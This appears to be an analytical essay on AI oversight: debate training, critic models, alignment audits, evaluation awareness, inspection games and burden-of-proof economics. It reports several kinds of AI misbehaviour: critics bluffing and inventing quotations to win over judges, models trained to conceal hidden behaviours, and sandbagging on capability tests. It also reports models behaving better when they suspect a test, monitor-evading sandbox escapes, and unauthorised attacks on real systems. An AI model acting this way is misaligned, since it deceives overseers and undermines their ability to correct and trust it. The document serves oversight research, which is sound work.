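The gains depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour whoever wrote more. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post with the same title as the paper that the generator's accuracy collapsed in those runs.

This is probably because the generator improves only if correct solutions earn more reward than wrong ones. If the critic gets all eight votes whatever the solution contains, both kinds earn nothing, and training does not favor correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues therefore tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty that grew the further the text ran over. Training stayed stable under all three limits, although at 150 words the critic grew more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

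A word limit also restricts honest criticism. A critic can explain in 150 words that the live system runs an older payment library, but might not have room to explain a fault that appears only when code in four files interacts during a timeout. The judge would then approve the faulty code.

Short critiques were also sometimes dishonest. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, because conceding brought no reward, and it behaved the same as a critic instructed only to attack. Some of its objections identified steps the generator had skipped, while others were about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. Against the weakened judge, it mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution and claiming that the generator had misread the question.

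Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a dishonest critic in principle, because after training the developer keeps only the generator's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. The critic's lies do no harm as long as they push the generator towards correct solutions. Brown-Cohen and Kenton are less comfortable with critics that rely on capital letters and on calling a flaw "catastrophic". The limits needed to restrain such critics may also block substantive criticism, and the judge may then miss subtle flaws.

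A separate test suggests that the judge is part of the problem. Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, and it learned to do this well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The model could recognise many errors that it could not get the judge to accept.

### Objections that win without being true

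A smaller experiment gave the critic more space to argue. In *Research Update: RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking* (2026), Wells, Velja and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on school competition problems, with a much weaker Llama model as the judge. In the longer version of their debate, the critic attacked the solution, the prover replied, and the critic had the last word. Each turn could be several hundred words long.

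Accuracy rose throughout training. With the weak judge, it ended between the accuracy reached with consultancy and with training on true answers, as the researchers had hoped. But after about 50 steps, the judge's verdicts became much less reliable, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, which Wells and colleagues call a *spurious-critique strategy*. Sometimes the critic agreed that a solution was correct, then declared it wrong in the final turn, when the prover could no longer reply. The same tactics also worked on a stronger judge, but more slowly.

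A model can learn mathematics from a judge that rejects most of its correct work, because in this method it makes eight attempts at each problem and learns from those that earn more reward than the average. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Correct solutions then earn four times as much reward on average, so the model learns to produce more of them. Learning stops only when the critic wins equally often against correct and wrong solutions, as may have happened in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit.

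Wells and colleagues present the results as preliminary. They based the main comparison on a single run of each method, spent more effort on the prompts for debate than for consultancy, and got similar results from the different methods with the stronger judge. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could solve most of these problems at the start. Both experiments point to the same main danger, though. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to produce critics that exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them.

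Wells and colleagues suggest penalising the critic when the prover can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides submit their final statements at the same time. Neither remedy had been tested when they wrote.

Developers could also leave the critic untrained. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and selecting those the judge rated highest. On programming problems, selecting by the judge's ratings alone made the chosen solutions less accurate. Adding a critique reversed this, and an ordinary critique worked about as well as the most damaging one in a batch of ten. If that held in real training, developers could get most of the benefit of an opponent without teaching it to manipulate the judge.

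The evidence conflicts on this point. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and they concluded that the critic has to train alongside the generator. The difference may lie in how strongly the generator is optimized to win. Choosing the best of 20 solutions optimizes it far less than a long training run, in which it has time to learn what a fixed critic overlooks. Arcadia Alignment also tested only 28 questions in its main experiments, too few to detect a small benefit from a better critic.

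### What an objection should cost

Spurious critiques undermine the rule that a claim stands unless the opponent raises a specific objection. If a judge gives way to any forceful objection, the opponent can meet its burden of production in a few sentences without identifying a real flaw. The prover then has to overcome a presumption that its work is wrong, and the judge rejects good work as well as bad.

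How much this matters depends on what the verdict is used for. In training, Elasky and colleagues consider it worse to accept a flawed solution than to reject a correct one, because accepting it reinforces bad reasoning, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. Wells and colleagues' finding that accuracy kept rising supports this view. But if the engineers used the same critic to decide which refund changes to merge, every successful false objection would block a good change or take up their time.

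Requiring the opponent to give checkable evidence as well is one way to protect the judge. In Elasky and colleagues' programming problems, the useful critiques often gave a specific input on which the solution would fail. An engineer can run the refund code on such an input and see whether it pays twice, however emphatic the critic is. This works less well for objections to a design or a research plan, because nobody can run those. All the training experiments described here used problems with answers that a program could check.

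## How overseers search for flaws

An overseer can also look for faults itself, without asking the AI system for a proof or setting up an opponent. *Flaw search* is any procedure in which the overseer, or a tool it runs, looks for faults in an output or a model. The output or model is accepted unless the search finds a fault, so the overseer carries the burden of production, and any fault it misses gets through. For the refund change, the engineers could have a second model look for bugs in the 30,000 lines. They could also examine the coding agent for bad tendencies, which would tell them something about its future changes as well.

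### Critic models

A *critic model* reads an output and lists its faults for a human reviewer. Critics trained as debaters learn whatever wins the debate, but two earlier projects at OpenAI trained critics to be useful to reviewers. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people wrote summaries of passages, some with a deliberate, hard-to-notice flaw. Other people then reviewed the summaries, either alone or with eight critiques from a model. They found the deliberate flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with the critiques. Their objections were about as reliable either way. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the objections valid when reviewers had the critiques and 73% when they worked alone.

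Even with help, the reviewers missed more than half of the deliberate flaws. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that a model can recognise a poor answer without being able to explain what is wrong with it. Larger models wrote better critiques, but the gap between recognising flaws and explaining them did not clearly shrink.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI critic on code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and recorded each one. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, spent about 50 minutes reviewing each program. CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, caught substantially more of the bugs than these reviewers did.

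The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. A second reviewer without critiques gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The critic was therefore good at choosing which answers to recheck, although about three quarters of its reports led to no substantial change.

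A critic that reports more problems finds more real bugs but also invents more. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance in their critic model, CriticGPT. They generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and scored them by predicted quality, plus a bonus for every passage criticised. A larger bonus led to more thorough critiques with more false claims, and the researchers did not know which setting was best. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques produced versions that were about as thorough but had fewer invented bugs.

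The best setting depends partly on how long false reports take to check. Suppose a cautious critic finds 60% of the flawed refund changes and raises two false reports per change, while an aggressive one finds 80% and raises ten. Among 1,000 changes with 20 flawed ones, the aggressive critic finds four more flaws and raises 8,000 more false reports. If an engineer needs 20 minutes to dismiss each false report, finding each additional flaw takes about 670 hours of work.

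The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a monitor to detect models cheating on its tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and it treats the resulting counts of cheating as lower bounds.

The programs on which CriticGPT succeeded were also short. McAleese and colleagues used programs of no more than one file and did not study bugs spread across many lines. The refund change covers several hundred files, and a fault in it may depend on how those files interact.

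### Rejecting a proof if any check finds an error

An overseer that runs a critic several times needs a way to combine its verdicts. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes *pessimistic verification*, in which the overseer rejects a proof if any of several checks finds an error. DeepSeek follows the same principle by requiring a proof to pass all 64 analyses.

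Majority voting works badly because most checks may miss a subtle error. If twelve checks err independently and each has a 30% chance of finding the error, at least one finds it 99% of the time, but a majority finds it only about 4% of the time. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, majority voting made almost no difference.

Like extra questions to a prover, extra checks also reject more sound work, so the method suits models that rarely invent errors.

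Repeating the same check also takes a lot of compute, so Huang and colleagues developed a *progressive* version. The model first checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. This takes at most seven checks, and the later ones focus on only a few lines. In one test, GPT-5-mini checked 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level problems that people had already graded.

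| | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One check of the whole proof | 91.7% | about 66% |
| Progressive checks | 85.0% | 81.6% |

In tests on a smaller set, the progressive method cost 1.4 cents per proof, compared with 0.6 cents for a single check and 7.1 cents for twelve repeated checks. The twelve checks did only slightly better than the progressive method.

Some of the apparent false alarms were correct. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that the human graders had accepted and GPT-5-mini had rejected. Ten contained a critical error the graders had missed, six had minor errors, and the objections to the other four were baseless. For the smaller Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. So a capable checker rejects fewer sound proofs than the table suggests, but a weak one does reject sound proofs. However, the review covered only disagreements of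 this kind, and the graders may also have wrongly failed some sound proofs.

Huang and colleagues suggest using the method on software but did not test it there. Proofs usually have a reading order, so they divide fairly naturally into parts. But in the refund code, each half could look correct even though the two handle a timeout in incompatible ways.

### Searching a whole model

Overseers can use an *alignment audit* to search a model for hidden or unintended behaviour that they could miss by checking outputs one at a time. To measure how well these audits work, researchers hold *auditing games*, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden fault and other teams try to identify it. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was graded and to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the objective.

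With only four teams, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The teams also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI agent, which can start afresh every time, to investigate 56 models.

Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is flattering every user, and another is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. A third is cheating on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. The researchers started from the open model Llama 3.3 70B and trained in each behaviour in two ways:

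- *Demonstrations*: the model learned from 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- *Documents*: the model learned from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which it had shown the behaviour.

Many of the models then admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would have made the search too easy. So the researchers trained them not to admit it, again in two ways. One method used only examples of answers that revealed nothing. The other also penalised the answers that had revealed the behaviour, and produced models that were harder to audit. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of training them in and two ways of hiding them gave 56 models.

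Sheshadri and colleagues used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any was right. They ran the investigator 16 times on each target with each tool.

Three of the tools make the target produce text outside its usual role. *Text completion* makes the target continue plain text with no chat format, *user sampling* makes it write the user's next message, and *prefilling* makes it begin a reply with chosen words. In the assisted version of each tool, a helper model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results.

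| What the agent had besides chat | Behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, unassisted | 34.5–35.0% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| "Honesty steering", which alters the model's internal activity | 22.3% |

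Assisted text completion had the best average success rate, 58.0%, but its results differed widely between models. The agent succeeded in about 85% of runs on models trained on documents, which, given the average, implies only about 31% on models trained on demonstrations. The tool may have worked so well on the first group because continuing plain text resembles the way those models learned their behaviour.

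The hardest models had learned the behaviour from demonstrations and been penalised for admitting it. The agent's success rate on these models averaged 22.2% across tools. No tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve made the agent do worse. An overseer rarely knows which of these groups a new model resembles, so a tool's record on easy targets may create false confidence.

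Flaws in real models could be harder or easier to find than these. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind can leave clear traces inside a model, whereas a fault that emerges from ordinary training might be more diffuse. But much stronger investigators than Haiku 4.5 now exist. Allowing ten guesses also makes the test lenient, because if a real auditor submitted ten suspicions, someone else would have to work out which was true. And because every model in the set has a planted behaviour, the success rates do not measure how often the agent would report a flaw in a sound model.

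### Why good evidence did not always help

Several tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to turn into a correct answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. It arose partly because the agent made poor use of its tools. The agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it, and when it used prefilling, it often supplied words that the target would probably have written anyway. The helper model closed much of this gap by producing varied prompts automatically.

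Noisy tools also distracted the agent from better lines of inquiry. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and half of those runs tested ideas taken from the summaries, such as whether the target was trying to preserve itself, though none of the planted behaviours was of that kind. With honesty steering, the target often admitted to faults it did not have, and the agent pursued them.

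The agent still had difficulty forming the right hypothesis. One tool, a *sparse autoencoder*, breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. For the model that cheats on programming problems, it found features related to the format of competition problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked whether the model was writing the answers directly into its code. Petri's summaries of another model described it growing more enthusiastic over a conversation. This was the planted behaviour, but the agent mistook it for a tendency to please the user.

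A good clue could still make a large difference. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Chatting with the model rarely exposed this. But when the helper made the model write users' messages, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent compared how the model treated people from different companies and identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs.

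### The statistics of finding nothing

Many searches find no flaws, and statistics limit what that can establish. Suppose the engineers run *n* test refunds through the new code and none pays twice. If each refund independently has probability *p* of paying twice, the chance that none does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. If the true rate were higher, the tests would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

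Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000, so a million refunds could still include about 1,000 double payments. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean trials.

The formula also assumes that the overseer notices every failure. If the engineers' check catches only 60% of double payments, the bound rises to 5/*n*, or about 1,670 in a million after 3,000 tests. The tests must also be independent. If the 3,000 tests are small variations on ten purchases, they may provide little more evidence than ten trials.

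Most importantly, the trials must represent real use. If the fault appears only when a payment times out, and payments never time out in the test system, no number of tests would reveal it.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can recognise that it is probably being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, the tests underestimate how often it fails in use.

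In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* described this as part of a wider decline in how well overseers can track what models do. In one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated.

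A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behaviour. But in the worst case, it would behave well whenever the thought occurred to it. If the thought occurred in 96% of 3,000 clean trials, only 120 would show how the model behaves otherwise. The upper bound on its failure rate when it doesn't think of a test would then be 2.5%, or up to 25,000 failures in a million uses, instead of 1,000.

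There is some direct evidence that models behave differently when they know they are being tested. For the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line that called the task part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. The added line also told the models outright that they were being tested, which they would normally have to guess.

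*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that a model's awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the audit's results for the effect of evaluation awareness.

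Some evaluators have declined to draw strong conclusions from clean results. According to a system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the testing firm Apollo Research found no serious misalignment in preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo placed little weight on the result. AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. However, AISI could not rule out that the models had behaved well because they recognised the test, and it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

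One response is to make the tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models as research assistants in a simulated AI company and built test runs that the models could not reliably tell from real use. A newer model may notice details that these models overlooked, so evaluators would have to check again with each new model. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings, partly because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. With such access, they could also alter the model's internal activity during a test. Developers could instead aim for *evaluation invariance*, in which a model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test. Its suspicion would then not affect the results, but someone would still have to establish that its behaviour was the same.

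Bad behaviour in a test is informative even if the model believed the situation wasn't real. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, however the model reasons about simulation. The result of a search is therefore more trustworthy if it reveals bad behaviour than if it doesn't.

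### Faults that nobody thought to rule out

The main advantage of search is that it needs no cooperation from the system. The engineers can look for bugs in the refund code even if the agent can't explain or prove anything, and an auditor can investigate a model that has learned to hide its behaviour. This matters most for work that no existing proof method covers, because strictly requiring proof would block all of it.

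If the system doesn't cooperate, the overseer's search has to keep up with the system's abilities. AISI tested whether a monitor that saw only a model's actions could detect its attempts to escape a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment. According to 凤凰网科技, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out in the weakest sandbox succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The test used a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and the figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

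A critic searching for flaws can also find ones that the specification doesn't cover. It could report that a retry causes a double payment when it gets a new refund number, which a proof about refund numbers would miss. It might also notice that the change exposes card numbers in a log.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests that relied on an unnoticed false assumption. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them, and in four incidents they broke into other organisations' systems. A search of about 141,000 transcripts uncovered three of these incidents.

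That search had relied on an AI agent to gather the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some. Anthropic found the missing transcripts, which contained the fourth incident, while preparing material for the outside evaluator METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

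## Which incentives each arrangement creates

A search as large as Anthropic's is expensive, and under a familiar legal principle, the party that can produce evidence more cheaply should bear the burden of producing it. But where the burden falls also changes how the parties behave. A system that has to supply evidence may choose what to reveal, and one that expects a search may risk trying to evade it.

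### The party with the cheaper evidence

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, model a court that sees only what the parties present. Suppose a patient claims that a surgeon was careless. Both know what the evidence shows, and either could present it at some cost. The party with the burden presents the evidence if it is favourable. The other party presents nothing, because it wins by default if the evidence doesn't appear. The court therefore reaches the right verdict under either rule, and the rules differ only in what the parties spend. The patient should have the burden if

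(chance of carelessness) × (patient's cost) < (chance of care) × (surgeon's cost).

A party should therefore not bear the burden just because its evidence is cheaper. In Hay and Spier's numerical example, the plaintiff's evidence costs 50% more than the defendant's, but the plaintiff should normally still bear the burden. Defendants in the example obey the law 90% of the time, so few plaintiffs would have a case to present. The burden moves to the defendant only if the court has already seen a warning sign that is more than six times as likely after carelessness as after proper care. A surgical instrument left inside the patient would probably be such a sign.

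For the refund change, the engineers correspond to the patient and the coding agent to the surgeon. If 2% of changes are flawed, the engineers bear the burden under the formula unless the agent's evidence costs less than a forty-ninth of theirs. However, the formula assumes that the engineers already know which changes are flawed. Hay and Spier also consider a court that investigates for itself. Such a court pays for every investigation, while a party that already knows the answer pays for evidence only when it helps its case.

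The engineers are more like that court. They would have to search all 1,000 changes, but an agent that knew the quality of its own work would document only the 980 good ones. The agent should then bear the burden if documenting a change, including the time engineers spend checking the documents, takes no more work than searching one. So when the overseer doesn't know which changes are bad, the simple principle applies again that the burden should fall on whoever can produce the evidence with less work. Giving the engineers the agent's complete logs would change little. Hay and Spier point out that a party who demands the other side's files may have to sift through them without knowing which are useful.

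In one economic model of litigation, the choice of burden doesn't affect how careful the defendant is, provided that the legal standard of care is efficient and both sides know the evidence. Sanchirico's *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* (2008), which treats lawsuits mainly as a way to influence behaviour, concludes instead that when a dispute is about one party's conduct, placing the burden on the other party gives the first the strongest incentive to behave well. For a dispute about an AI system's conduct, that would favour putting the burden on the engineers, even if their evidence cost more. However, Sanchirico's result concerns people who anticipate a lawsuit, and it may not carry over to an AI model in training.

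### Reading silence as bad news

A system that must supply evidence might reveal only what helps it. Economists have an optimistic answer, the *unravelling* argument. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) imagines a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot lie about them. Grossman had made essentially the same argument.

Suppose a change is equally likely to be good, fair or poor, and these grades are worth 90, 60 and 30 points to the engineers. The agent has evidence of the grade and earns more when the engineers value the change more highly.

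1. If the agent never supplied evidence, the engineers would value every change at the average, 60. An agent with a good change would therefore gain by revealing it.
2. Silence now means that the change is fair or poor, so the engineers value an undocumented change at 45. An agent with a fair change gains by revealing that too.
3. Only poor changes are left without evidence, and the engineers value them at 30.

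The engineers learn every grade without searching. They also don't need a formal rule against undocumented work, because it makes sense to assume the worst about it. Milgrom calls this attitude "extreme skepticism".

Missing evidence is informative only if the system had a reason to provide it. When the engineers accept every change in which they find no flaw, an agent with a good change gains nothing by documenting it, so they can infer nothing about a change's quality from missing evidence. If they refuse undocumented changes, missing evidence suggests a flaw. Hay and Spier observe that either pattern can sustain itself, since each party acts on what it expects the court to infer. They suggest viewing a burden of proof as a way to select one of the two.

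Unravelling depends on evidence that nobody can forge, but AI systems can violate that assumption. It also depends on the buyer knowing when the salesman is withholding something. In a variant where the buyer can take in only *k* of the salesman's facts, Milgrom shows that the salesman may report the *k* most favourable ones. The buyer then assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. Three engineers with two days to review 30,000 lines are in much the same position.

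### When an honest system has nothing to show

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers often withhold forecasts that would move their company's share price but not its earnings. His explanation was that investors can't be sure a manager has any information to disclose, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

In the example with three grades, suppose the agent has no evidence about its change half the time. Agents with evidence of a good or fair change still reveal it, so three quarters of the undocumented changes come from agents with no evidence and one quarter from agents hiding a poor grade. The engineers therefore value an undocumented change at 52.5. Hiding a poor grade raises their valuation of the change from 30 to 52.5, while an honest agent without evidence gets 52.5 instead of the average of 60. If agents lacked evidence only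 10% of the time, the engineers would value an undocumented change at 37.5, so hiding a poor grade would help much less.

The self-proving models that Amit and colleagues trained show how large this effect can be. Only about 3% of the answers that their first model failed to prove were wrong. After better training, the model was no more accurate, but it proved far more of its correct answers, and about 42% of the few answers it still left unproved were wrong. A missing proof was now much stronger evidence of an error. An overseer who plans to refuse undocumented work therefore has reason to help honest systems document it.

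An agent may also stay silent because producing evidence would lose it too many points. Smith's lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, list costly disclosure, which Verrecchia modelled in 1983, alongside Dye's explanation. If an agent always has evidence but loses 20 points by documenting a change, it would keep only 40 of the 60 points for a fair change. It could get 45 by staying silent and being grouped with the poor changes.

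Harsher penalties for concealment do not always increase disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, studied a seller who owes buyers damages if they later learn that he withheld an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often when the damages or the chance of discovery rise. One likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset sold without an estimate. That reason could apply to an AI company that owes its customers damages, but hardly to a model, because a model does not pay damages.

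Finally, the system has to know what its audience would consider good news. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) discusses companies that stay silent because they are unsure what their audience prefers. An AI system may likewise be unsure whether a high score on a test of hacking skill would bring it more responsibility or tighter restrictions.

### Why auditors stop auditing

When the overseer searches for flaws, the system must decide whether a shortcut is worth the risk. Game theorists model this as an *inspection game*. Suppose the agent can cheat by skipping the tests for payments that time out. It gains *g* = 1 if nobody notices and loses *P* = 9 if an audit catches it. Each audit lowers the engineers' payoff by *c* = 1 and detects cheating with probability *d*. Detecting it prevents a loss of *L* = 50.

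If the engineers audited every change with a reliable method, cheating would never pay and the audits would be a waste. If they never audited, cheating would always pay. So neither extreme is stable, and both sides end up acting unpredictably. When the engineers audit a share *a* of changes, a cheating agent gains on average (1 − *ad*)*g* − *adP*. This is zero when

*a* = *g* / (*d*(*g* + *P*)).

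The engineers are indifferent about auditing when its cost equals the average loss it prevents, which happens when the cheating rate is *c* / (*dL*). The next table gives the results. Its last column assumes the engineers announce an audit rate just above the first figure and keep to it.

| Chance that an audit detects cheating | Audit rate | Cheating rate | Engineers' average cost per change | Cost with a binding commitment |
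|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 2% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 20% | 4% | 2 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 48.5 | 48.5 |

When *d* is below 10%, no audit rate deters cheating, because an agent gains on average even if the engineers audit every change. At 5%, the engineers still audit every change, since each audit costs 1 and prevents an average loss of 2.5. Below 2%, auditing is no longer worthwhile. Auditors of real models may not be far above these limits. The AuditBench investigator identified the planted behaviour in the benchmark's hardest group of models about 22% of the time. With *d* at 22%, the audit rate would be 45% and the cheating rate 9%.

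The cheating rate does not depend on the penalty, *P*. If *P* rises from 9 to 99, the engineers audit a tenth as often and the agent cheats just as much as before. The engineers' motive to audit depends on finding cheating. Once cheating becomes rare, busy engineers skip audits, and the agent benefits from cheating again.

Committing to audits in advance solves this problem because the engineers must then audit even when they expect to find nothing. With perfect detection, auditing just over 10% of changes makes cheating unprofitable and costs about 0.1 per change instead of 1. The checker does better by choosing its strategy first, as in a prover-verifier game. But the commitment has to be credible, and a payment company under pressure to ship code would be tempted to abandon it after a year of clean audits.

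An overseer who refuses work without evidence is tempted to approve that evidence too easily. If the engineers neglect their checks, changes pile up and people complain, so the neglect is soon obvious. When the overseer has to search for flaws instead, the temptation is to stop looking, because a neglected search produces a record with no flaws, which looks the same as success.

### Hiding ability without being able to fake it

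An AI system can deliberately fail a problem it is able to solve, but it can't pass an honest test of an ability it lacks. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds a theory on this asymmetry and uses it to analyse *sandbagging*, in which a system deliberately performs below its ability on a test.

In one theory of oversight, the overseer doesn't know the system's preferences, the actions it can take or the information it has. The overseer commits in advance to rules that turn the system's report into rewards or permissions. A report can be a test score, an interview, a track record or a proposed action awaiting approval. The rules have to deter the system from misreporting and then misbehaving, for example by pretending to be weak and then using its permissions to do damage.

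The sandbagging example can easily be restated with refunds. Suppose an agent pays refunds, and the right amount is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The agent always knows the right amount but prefers to pay more than that by a fixed sum, called its *bias*. The company can't see the right amount, so it can only set an upper limit on payments. Its loss is the square of the difference between the refund paid and the right amount.

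If the agent overpays by $10, the best limit is $90. Customers owed between $80 and $100 then all get $90, and the overpayments and underpayments in that range cancel out on average. In general, the best limit is $100 minus the bias, so a more biased agent should have a lower limit. Now suppose the company has either a weaker agent that can't handle refunds above $80 or a stronger one that can handle all refunds.

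| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| *If the stronger agent is less biased* | | |
| Overpayment | $40 | $10 |
| Best limit | $60 | $90 |
| *If the stronger agent is more biased* | | |
| Overpayment | $10 | $40 |
| Best limit | $80 | $60 |

In the first case, the company can test the agent and set its limit based on the score. The stronger agent has no reason to fail, because failing would lower its limit from $90 to $60. The weaker agent would like the $90 limit but can't pass the test. The company does as well as if it had known everything about the agent from the start.

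In the second case, the stronger agent can deliberately fail the test to get the $80 limit meant for the weaker one. To prevent this, the company must never give a lower score a looser limit. Its best option is then a single limit for both agents, about $71 if the two are equally likely, which it could have set without a test. Bergemann and colleagues prove the same for a whole range of abilities. Testing achieves nothing if bias rises with ability, but it achieves as much as full knowledge would if bias falls as ability rises.

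Bias may also rise with capability and then fall. If bias is greatest in moderately capable systems and the most capable systems are well aligned, the best policy is to set one limit for the middle group and loosen it for systems that prove they are among the most capable.

This result matters for how AI companies test for dangerous abilities. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability, so a high score is bad news for a system that wants freedom of action. Unravelling can't help here, because it starts when the system with the best news proves it. Under these policies, the best news is that a system lacks a dangerous ability, and failing a test can't prove that, because a system with the ability can fail too.

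Bergemann and colleagues cite studies in which models deliberately underperformed after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions or to removal of the ability. They also cite a 2026 study of whether models can resist reinforcement learning by avoiding the actions that would reveal an ability. Evaluators have some countermeasures, such as adding a little random noise to the model to draw out hidden ability. A reliable countermeasure would weaken the asymmetry by making ability harder to conceal.

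### Training is not payment

The economic models describe people who weigh gains against losses. Unlike a fine, which only takes a person's money, training changes the model itself. The inspection game can still apply to training, even if the model has no foresight. If *g* and *P* are rewards during training and the audit rate is too low, cheating earns more on average than honest work, so training reinforces cheating. With perfect detection, the threshold audit rate is still 10%.

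A developer can also set penalties in training that no court could impose, since raising the number takes no extra resources. With *P* = 999, an audit that detects only 5% of cheating needs to cover just 2% of changes to deter it. False alarms limit this approach. If the audit also flags 5% of honest changes, honest work incurs almost the same penalties as cheating, and no audit rate can make honesty the better choice. Very large penalties therefore deter cheating only if the audit flags cheating more often than honest work.

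The main danger is that training rewards escaping detection as well as being honest. Bergemann and colleagues describe two ways a model could come to misreport. It may understand that its behaviour in a test affects how people treat it later. Or developers may repeatedly correct the misconduct they detect, leaving tendencies that appear only when oversight is weak. This second process doesn't require the model to understand anything about its situation. They point to an experiment in which training against a monitor of the model's written reasoning taught the model to hide its intentions while still exploiting the task. If the refund agent can tell which changes the engineers will audit, training may teach it to cheat only on the others.

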